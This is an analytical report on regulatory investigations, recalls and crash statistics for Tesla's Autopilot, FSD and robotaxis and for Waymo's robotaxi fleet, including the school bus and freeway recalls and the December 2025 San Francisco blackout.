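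Of the 956 crashes, 29 were fatal, but only 13 of the fatal crashes were among the 467. All 13 were frontal collisions, and they killed 14 people. In one of them, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway. The lorry was in view long enough that an attentive driver could have avoided it. The figure of 29 overstates Autopilot's role because it includes crashes that another driver caused. But 13 may be too low, since investigators excluded four fatal crashes for lack of data, and NHTSA wrote "at least 13".

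NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with an Autopilot that was easy to switch on and did much of the driving. It said this created a "critical safety gap" between drivers' expectations of Autopilot and its actual capabilities. Rival systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed automatically, but Autopilot resisted the adjustment and then switched off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot", noting that competitors used words such as "assist" and "team".

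### The recall and the doubts about it

On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars, practically every Autopilot-equipped Tesla on American roads. It accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with five parts, described in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

- larger attention warnings, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y
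- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- an optional setting in which cancelling Autosteer also cancels cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably

Nearly every car received it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives 2,007,492 updated cars, or almost 99%.

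NHTSA doubted that the update had fixed the defect, so it opened a recall query on the day it closed the investigation (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It had already found 20 crashes in updated cars: nine frontal collisions, six on slippery roads and five after the driver accidentally cancelled Autosteer. In tests with the camera obscured, its engineers found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new software. The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the new monitoring after releasing it.

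The 20 crashes alone show little about whether the update worked. They occurred over four and a half months, a lower rate than the roughly 17 crashes a month that NHTSA had counted in the same three groups in the year to August 2023, but the count of 20 was preliminary, Tesla had not updated every car at once, and neither figure accounts for miles driven. The test result and the optional setting are stronger reasons to doubt the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison, but in more than two and a half years the agency has not published a conclusion about whether the update worked.

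### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Sun glare, fog or dust can obscure a camera's view of the road, so Tesla added software to detect such conditions and warn the driver. On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD's performance in poor visibility. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that the investigation initially covered 2.4 million cars, and that NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026, a step the agency must take before it can seek a recall.

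The upgrade notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes investigators had reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Even an attentive driver may be slow to step in when sun glare obscures the camera's view. The driver can lower the sun visor and see the road well enough, without knowing that the camera can't. The driver then reasonably expects the car to brake for the vehicle ahead, and loses time waiting for it.

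Tesla started work on better detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's own analysis found that the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more than nine.

In 2024 Tesla changed the warning that FSD was "degraded" from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why in July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It also asked whether 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, were accurate. One was that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked whether he could text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Musk also shared a video of a driver making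 espresso and leaning back out of reach of the wheel. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

The traffic violations case concerns mistakes that can surprise a driver who is watching the road. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In six of the crashes, a car on FSD entered a junction against a red light, sometimes after stopping completely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since made a fix. In other reports, FSD steered into oncoming lanes.

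With Autopilot, the typical hazard was visible for several seconds. Drivers have much less warning when a car stops properly at a red light and then pulls away. NHTSA is therefore investigating whether such manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision". It had 80 reports by December 2025. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Electrek (2026) described repeated delays in Tesla's replies, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records another extension in March.

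Fatal crashes continued to appear in federal filings in late 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported that a Tesla had crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed Phillip Eastman. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more. Tesla had redacted details in the filings, so the public cannot judge what part the software played.

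Describing Autopilot as "engaged" in a crash can also mislead, because the driver may have overridden it. In Texas, a Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### The Benavides verdict

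A Florida jury had to divide the blame for a crash involving a similar override. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which stopped Autopilot from braking.

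In August 2025 the federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, 67% responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury did not accept that McGee's greater share of the fault excused Tesla's design. Its verdict is close to NHTSA's view that drivers misused Autopilot in ways Tesla could have foreseen.

Tesla's case is now before a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million. The attorneys general argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

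### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor. It reported 14 crashes in the first eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), and 17 by March 2026.

Tesla released descriptions of 17 Robotaxi crashes in spring 2026. Until then, it had withheld every description in full as confidential business information, so the public could learn little about the crashes. Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to do this, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

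The crash descriptions were mostly less alarming than the secrecy had suggested. Electrek, often a critic of Tesla, judged that the software was not at fault in most of the crashes. In several, another vehicle had hit a stationary Tesla. The average speed was 5.9 mph, and nobody suffered a major injury, according to the electric vehicle news site EVwire. But Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two crashes happened while staff were steering the car remotely. Remote driving goes well beyond remote assistance and adds a new way for humans to make mistakes.

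*Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a blog post by the Tesla accessories seller BASENOR, reports that Tesla began running some Austin cars without a safety monitor in January 2026 and later did the same in Dallas and Houston. The early crash record therefore comes largely from cars with a monitor and can't show how the software performs alone. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that a later filing, for mid-June to mid-July, listed two incidents, and in both a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla. One month is too short to establish much.

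On 3 September 2026, Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The cars have no permanent steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over in the usual way. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified an estimated 1,000 of the cars (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos and alleged no crashes (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

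### Tesla's defence and its statistics

Tesla answers criticism of its driver assistance by saying that it tells drivers to supervise. It describes FSD as requiring a fully attentive driver at all times, so a driver who looks away is breaking its rules. That matters for legal responsibility, but it is a weak safety argument. Tesla accepted in its own recall filing that Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse, and its chief executive has told a customer that texting is sometimes fine.

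Tesla also argues that its cars crash less often per mile with driver assistance on than the average American car does. That comparison would show that the software makes driving safer only if the roads, the cars and the definition of a crash were the same on both sides.

People use Autopilot largely on highways, which have few pedestrians or junctions and fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The national average includes city streets as well. FSD also works on city streets, so the difference in roads matters less for it, but drivers still choose when to use it and can take over when the driving gets difficult. Most Teslas are also much newer than the average American car, which is more than 12 years old, and have automatic emergency braking whether or not Autopilot is on. A fairer comparison would be with Teslas driven by hand on the same roads.

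The definition of a crash may matter even more. According to NHTSA, Tesla's published rates have typically counted crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Comparing only the airbag crashes of an average fleet with all police-reported crashes would make the fleet look more than five times safer than average. Tesla can also miss severe crashes, because a car can't send data if it has no mobile signal or the crash damages its antenna. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA complaining of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's figures. The letter also cited former Tesla workers who had seen videos of FSD nearly hitting children, but such videos can't establish a crash rate.

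Critics of the robotaxis have made a similar mistake in the other direction. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) calculated one crash every 57,000 miles, from 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, and compared that with Tesla's benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles. Fortune (2026) used an average of one crash every 500,000 miles and concluded that the robotaxis were eight times worse than human drivers. But robotaxi operators must report even very light contacts, including when someone else hits a parked robotaxi, while human drivers rarely report such bumps.

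Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure the driver and the software together. When a driver prevents a crash by braking for a red light that FSD was about to run, FSD's published crash rate stays lower. A low crash rate under supervision is therefore reassuring for people who use FSD attentively, but it is poor evidence that the software could drive safely alone. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, split by model and by whether FSD, Autopilot or the driver was in control. With a complete count of crashes, those figures would allow a comparison between FSD and the same models driven manually, but they would not account for differences in the roads driven.

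## Waymo's school bus and freeway failures, 2025 to 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, had about 4,500 robotaxis in late 2026. Unlike Teslas using driver assistance, these cars have no driver who can step in when the software makes a mistake. Twice within a year, Waymo updated its fleet to remove a dangerous behaviour, first around school buses and then in closed freeway lanes, but similar incidents followed both updates.

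### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the left side, is out, because children may be about to cross the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the left side past the stop arm.

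A local television station aired video of the incident, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on that one report. The agency reasoned in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that there had probably been other such incidents, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Many incidents had occurred in Austin, Texas, where the school district's buses carry cameras that film passing cars. By late November the district had documented 19 and had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it had a software fix. The agency sent formal questions on 3 December.

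Two days later Waymo announced a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said its recent software fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools. Atlanta's schools, which recorded six violations, also asked Waymo to stay away during pickup and drop-off.

### An update that caused the problem, and one meant to fix it

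In its recall filing of 10 December, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the school bus failures to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo's software includes features that stop the car from holding up buses and other "priority vehicles", and these had caused no known trouble around school buses before the release. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way.

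As with Uber's braking delay and Cruise's pulling over, a feature meant to prevent a common nuisance had made the car dangerous.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. The fix made the cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of its way, and every affected car had it by 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked the behaviour to 12 traffic citations from between 25 September and 14 November, but to no collisions.

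Austin alone had documented 19 incidents by then. Some may not have led to a citation, and others may have had a cause that the fix did not address.

The best documented incident after the fix involved a wrong answer from a remote assistance agent. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

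Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Human drivers break this rule too, and Waymo had considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall. But the robotaxi had correctly stopped, and would have stayed there longer if the remote assistant had answered correctly. Remote assistance is meant to prevent errors when the software is uncertain, but here it led a safely stopped car to break the law. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

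Education Week (2026) reported that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January. That month a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Federal investigators are treating that collision as a separate case.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

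The filing, RQ26006, does not disclose how many incidents that was. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked the total as confidential. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March.

The fix may have worked better than NHTSA's finding suggests. Waymo finished replacing the faulty release after only about two months of wide use, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Even if the fix had cut monthly violations by three quarters, most of the incidents could still have come after it. Incident counts by month and by miles driven would show whether the rate fell.

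Waymo's reply is encouraging but has a similar weakness. A citation depends on somebody recording the car and reporting it, and the first violation that Waymo traced to the August release brought no citation. Schools are also closed for much of the summer. Still, the period since March includes the start of a new school year, when the Austin district was presumably watching closely. The behaviour probably became less common, but quite possibly has not stopped. Neither Waymo's recall query nor Tesla's has produced a published conclusion yet.

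Grid regulators have no equivalent procedure. If a grid operator retunes its load forecast after a day of poor predictions, no outside agency routinely checks whether the change worked.

### Why a simple rule is hard to secure

A learner driver told once to stop for a school bus with flashing lights will usually do so for buses of any make, in any weather. A programmer can write the same rule in a line of code, but the software relies on learned models to detect the bus and its lights, and those models are usually, but not always, right.

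The software first has to distinguish a school bus from other large vehicles. It then has to detect that the lights are flashing, which takes several camera images because a flashing light is dark part of the time. The stop arm may be edge-on to the camera or hidden behind a lorry. State law may exempt a car on the far side of a divided road, so the software also has to account for the road's layout. Finally, the car has to stay stopped until the signals end, even if another part of the software would otherwise make it move.

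Engineers could make the rule stricter, so that the car stops for anything resembling an active school bus and doesn't move until a person confirms that the way is clear. The car would then make more needless stops, including in front of parked buses, and would rely more on remote assistance, which gave the wrong answer on East Oltorf Street.

Testing an update is hard mainly because the failure is rare. Suppose a car wrongly passes a stopped school bus with probability *p* at each encounter. The chance of no violations in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A clean record over *n* encounters therefore shows only that the failure rate is below about 3 in *n*, with 95% confidence.

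After 3,000 encounters without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If the fleet met a hypothetical 1,000 stopped buses on a school day, that rate would mean about one violation every day. Demonstrating a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 encounters without a violation.

Simulation can supply large numbers of test encounters, but the calculation assumes that they resemble real ones. Engineers tend to build tests from failures they already know about. A simulation of the car's software would not have revealed the 12 January incident unless it had also modelled an agent giving the wrong answer.

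A regulator who confirms that one software release behaves well around school buses can be less sure about the next, because each update may change that behavior. The August 2025 update did so unintentionally, because the models that predict what other road users will do affect almost every driving decision. Engineers can rerun their old tests after each update, a practice called regression testing, but this catches only problems in the situations those tests cover.

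### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also entered freeway construction zones again after a fix. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes where work was under way.

Waymo took its cars off freeways while it looked for the causes. In its filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it said the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Software that gives too much weight to avoiding slow traffic or an obstacle can steer a car into an empty lane behind a row of cones.

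The resulting recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, gave the zones a higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a zone anyway. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. Eleven incidents in six weeks is close to the 13 listed in the earlier recall, although Waymo's freeway mileage may have grown in the meantime.

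The California DMV, which had suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, banned Waymo from state freeways after two events in the Bay Area. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, but it was probably the group of three incidents that Waymo recorded on 9 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places both events in that week, and Rivers puts the Burlingame event a day before the other.

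The other event was on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break. A patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic, usually so that crews can clear something from the road ahead. A Waymo car moved onto the shoulder to get past, and the police had to block its way.

A traffic break has no cones, signs or markings, so a driver who has never seen one has to work out what the patrol car is doing. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first one confused him, but he stayed behind the police anyway. He may be right that a Waymo car that got through would probably have avoided hitting anyone, but the crew ahead would have been working on a road they believed the police had cleared.

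### California's bar and the November recalls

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from driverless driving on the state's freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections made after 18 May. When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo said it had also paused freeway driving in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been using freeways in five metropolitan areas, two of them in California.

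Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The recall for closed freeway lanes had no final remedy as of 30 November, and Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways while it worked on one. The DMV will keep its ban in place until the company shows it has corrected the problem.

The other recall concerns junctions where police officers or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, then something blocked its view of the officer, and there was a collision. A human driver would normally assume that the officer's last signal still applied. Waymo finished updating its software for this on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall.

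### What kind of situation recurs

Waymo has now filed eight recalls since the start of 2024. The number of vehicles rises partly because the fleet has grown.

| Filed | Vehicles | Situation | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Pickup towed backwards | Predicted its motion wrongly and hit it |
| June 2024 | 672 | Utility pole in an alley | Underrated the damage a pole could do, and hit it |
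| May 2025 | 1,212 | Gates, chains and similar barriers | Hit them |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school buses | Drove on before the signals ended |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | Slowed but did not stop |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | Drove in at speed |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | Drove in and kept going |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Traffic directed by hand | Did not stay stopped when the view of an officer was blocked |

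Hogan's explanation is that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules, because people wave each other through and police improvise. This fits the failures involving the traffic break, the hand signals, and the dark traffic lights that stalled Waymo's cars during a power cut in San Francisco. It does not fit those involving a utility pole or a flood. School bus stops aren't improvised either, and school buses are on American roads every school day, so a lack of examples can hardly be the main reason for that failure.

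In most of these cases, the software detected the important object but apparently gave it too little weight. The cars detected the pickup, the pole and the school buses. In the flood case, an empty car in San Antonio, on a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water it might not be able to cross and drove in at reduced speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explains only that its cars may slow but not stop in this situation. Wrong priorities were at least part of the cause of the spring construction incidents.

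Better sensors would do little to prevent this pattern of failures. The software has to balance many aims, such as keeping moving, staying out of others' way and avoiding hazards, and a balance that works on ordinary roads can fail when one consideration, such as a lane closure, should override the rest. However, the pattern is drawn from Waymo's own brief explanations, and eight recalls are a small sample of its cars' errors.

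### One fix for every car, and one flaw in every car

Waymo's supporters can point to how quickly it corrects its fleet. It updated more than 3,000 cars for the school bus problem within 18 days of deciding to. Ticketing a human driver for passing a school bus improves that one driver at best, and doesn't help the next year's new drivers. Waymo says its cars already have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and each fleet-wide correction should improve that record.

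The same arrangement spread the school bus flaw, which a single release put into most of the fleet within about four weeks. Waymo generally introduces its software in stages, which should reveal a serious fault before every car has it, but a small group of cars may not encounter enough school buses to expose a rare fault. The first violation that Waymo traced to the August release happened on 22 September, when the release was in wide use.

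The freeway incidents look like common-cause failures, as the two Phoenix collisions were. They came in clusters of five, seven and three cars on a single day. To stop such a cluster, Waymo has to notice the first mistakes in time to divert the other cars.

Both readings are correct, and which matters more depends on how well Waymo understands the fault. An update can remove a clear, narrow cause from every car in days, but if several causes produce the same behaviour, it may remove only one of them. The freeway incidents recurred, which suggests that Waymo had not found all the causes in June, or that its fix was inadequate for closures unlike those it had studied.

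Restricting where the cars may drive is a cruder remedy than changing their software, but far easier to verify. A robotaxi that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. Waymo accepted such limits for freeways, and for places and times with a high risk of flooding, but refused Austin's request to stop driving when children travel to and from school. It had an argument for refusing, since some of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Even so, a pause until the new software had a longer record would have been a modest burden and would have prevented the incident on East Oltorf Street.

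The risks will grow with Waymo's fleet, which the company reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars. The August 2025 release led to 12 known citations in seven weeks among about 3,000 cars. At the same rate, a fleet of 20,000 would receive nearly 80 in the same period.

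## When a power cut stopped a robotaxi fleet

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of its traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis could cross junctions without working lights, and did so thousands of times that day. But they sometimes sent a request for human confirmation first, and by early evening there were more requests than Waymo's staff could answer promptly. The cars waited where they were, and some blocked buses and emergency vehicles.

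Waymo's cars had kept moving around school buses and closed freeway lanes when they should have stopped. In the blackout, stopping was the cautious choice for each car, but much of the harm came from many cars stopping at once.

### The blackout and the backlog

The power went off in stages. CBS News' *Major outage leaves more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco without power* reports a first outage at about 9:40 am. T&D World's *PG&E Continues Restoration Efforts Following Substation Fire Impacting 130,000 Customers* (2025) reports that the main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later at roughly 130,000 customers. The last customers got their power back at 4:31 am on 23 December, according to the utility, PG&E (2025).

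A blackout on this scale was foreseeable. On 20 December 2003, exactly 22 years earlier, a fire at PG&E's Mission Substation cut off power to more than 100,000 San Francisco customers. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates both PG&E and paid robotaxi rides, investigated that fire. PG&E had not installed smoke detectors at the substation, despite its own analysis of a previous fire.

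Waymo (2026) told the commission in a filing that it designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and then take turns. In some cases the car also asks remote assistance to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer. The precaution makes sense because a car that mistook a working red light for a dead one could drive into crossing traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

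Remote assistance agents don't watch the cars continuously, and a car can reject their advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars.

The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

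| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First dark traffic signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car stops it on the way |
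| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car blocking the route to another fire |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of driverless cars causing trouble |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the blacked-out area. Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Some cars stopped more than once, so KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority were counting stops rather than cars when they reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

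The number of stops is an imperfect measure of the backlog. It includes cars that were stuck in traffic, and Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or how long cars waited beyond two minutes.

The surge at 5 pm also can't explain the earlier problems. Waymo reported no notable problems in the first hours of the outage, but one of its cars was in firefighters' way at 2:20 pm, at the fire that caused the blackout. City dispatchers began calling Waymo's emergency hotline at about 3 pm.

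The public knew the same afternoon how many customers had lost power, but Waymo took much longer to release its figures. At a hearing on 9 January, the company said only that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then released it on 30 January.

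### How a shared cause overwhelms a staff

A company can run remote assistance with few people as long as its cars need help at different times. Take a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each of which needs help for one minute a day, at a random moment. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the average number of open requests is

1,000 × 1 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 0.7

The number of open requests varies by chance, but it would reach five or more less than 0.1% of the time, so a staff of five would almost never keep a car waiting.

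Now suppose that a blackout makes 300 of the cars request help at the same moment. Five agents can answer five requests a minute, so the last car waits about an hour. If the cars needed help independently, this many simultaneous requests would practically never occur, but a blackout makes them likely because it affects all the cars at once. Common-cause failures are dangerous because average demand, and even the ordinary variation around it, is almost no help in planning for a day when the units fail together.

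The problem gets worse if the cars keep driving. Suppose each of the 300 cars meets another dark signal after five minutes and sends another request. The five agents still clear only five requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once an hour (300 ÷ 5 = 60 minutes). Each car waits 55 minutes for every five minutes of driving, so about 275 of the 300 cars are stopped at any moment. This continues until the lights come back on or the company takes cars off the road. The company would need at least 50 agents to keep up, ten times its ordinary staff.

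This example doesn't show exactly what happened that evening, because Waymo's cars requested checks only at some signals and its staff was larger. Seventy agents could probably have handled a steady flow, since 7,000 crossings spread over the six hours from noon come to about 19 a minute, even if every crossing needs a one-minute check. Presumably the requests came in bunches, took longer than a minute each, or reached fewer agents than Waymo had on duty in February.

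Any backup is less useful when the same event can disable both it and the component it backs up. If a component and its backup each fail once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. But if one in ten of those failures has a cause that affects both, they fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often. The San Francisco blackout affected several of Waymo's safeguards at once. It knocked out traffic signals, which increased demand for remote assistance, and cut power to Waymo's facilities. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), it also knocked out cellular networks, which could have cut cars off from remote staff, although Waymo blames the stoppages on the backlog of assistance requests.

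### Safe for one car, unsafe for a city

Stopping to ask staff for help is a sensible fallback for a single robotaxi on a city street. A stationary car is unlikely to hurt anyone, and other drivers can usually get around it. Cruise's car should have done this after it hit a pedestrian in 2023. Staff were connected to it within five seconds. Stopping to ask works badly when the car has to wait half an hour for an answer.

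Stopped cars also add to each other's delays. A car waiting at a junction holds up the traffic behind it, and if the queue reaches the previous junction, it can block the crossing traffic there too. Smith pointed out that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He thinks this may be difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

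A blackout creates more emergencies, as people get stuck in lifts and building alarms go off. San Francisco's emergency operators received 3,978 calls that day, against an average of 2,785, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%. The ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm arrived 40 minutes late. Near the second fire, a Waymo car blocked a fire crew even though the city had twice messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. Another stalled car delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

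Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overwhelmed too. Dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to it, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo had a warning six months earlier, on 8 June, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response and the company acted only after a text message from the mayor.

The city's agencies recorded delays but no injuries, and acknowledged that they couldn't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. They also believe they missed many incidents, because their staff had more urgent work than reporting them.

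### What Waymo changed

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, since requests were clearly surging by 5 pm but Waymo kept offering rides for almost another hour. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. Suspending a robotaxi service resembles load shedding on a grid, since it denies some customers service to protect everyone else and works best when done early. Reports to the city peaked after Waymo suspended service, because the suspension did not move the cars that were already stuck.

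Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that cars there then don't need to contact remote assistance about dark signals. The company says it has also given its hotline staff more training and now sorts problems by urgency.

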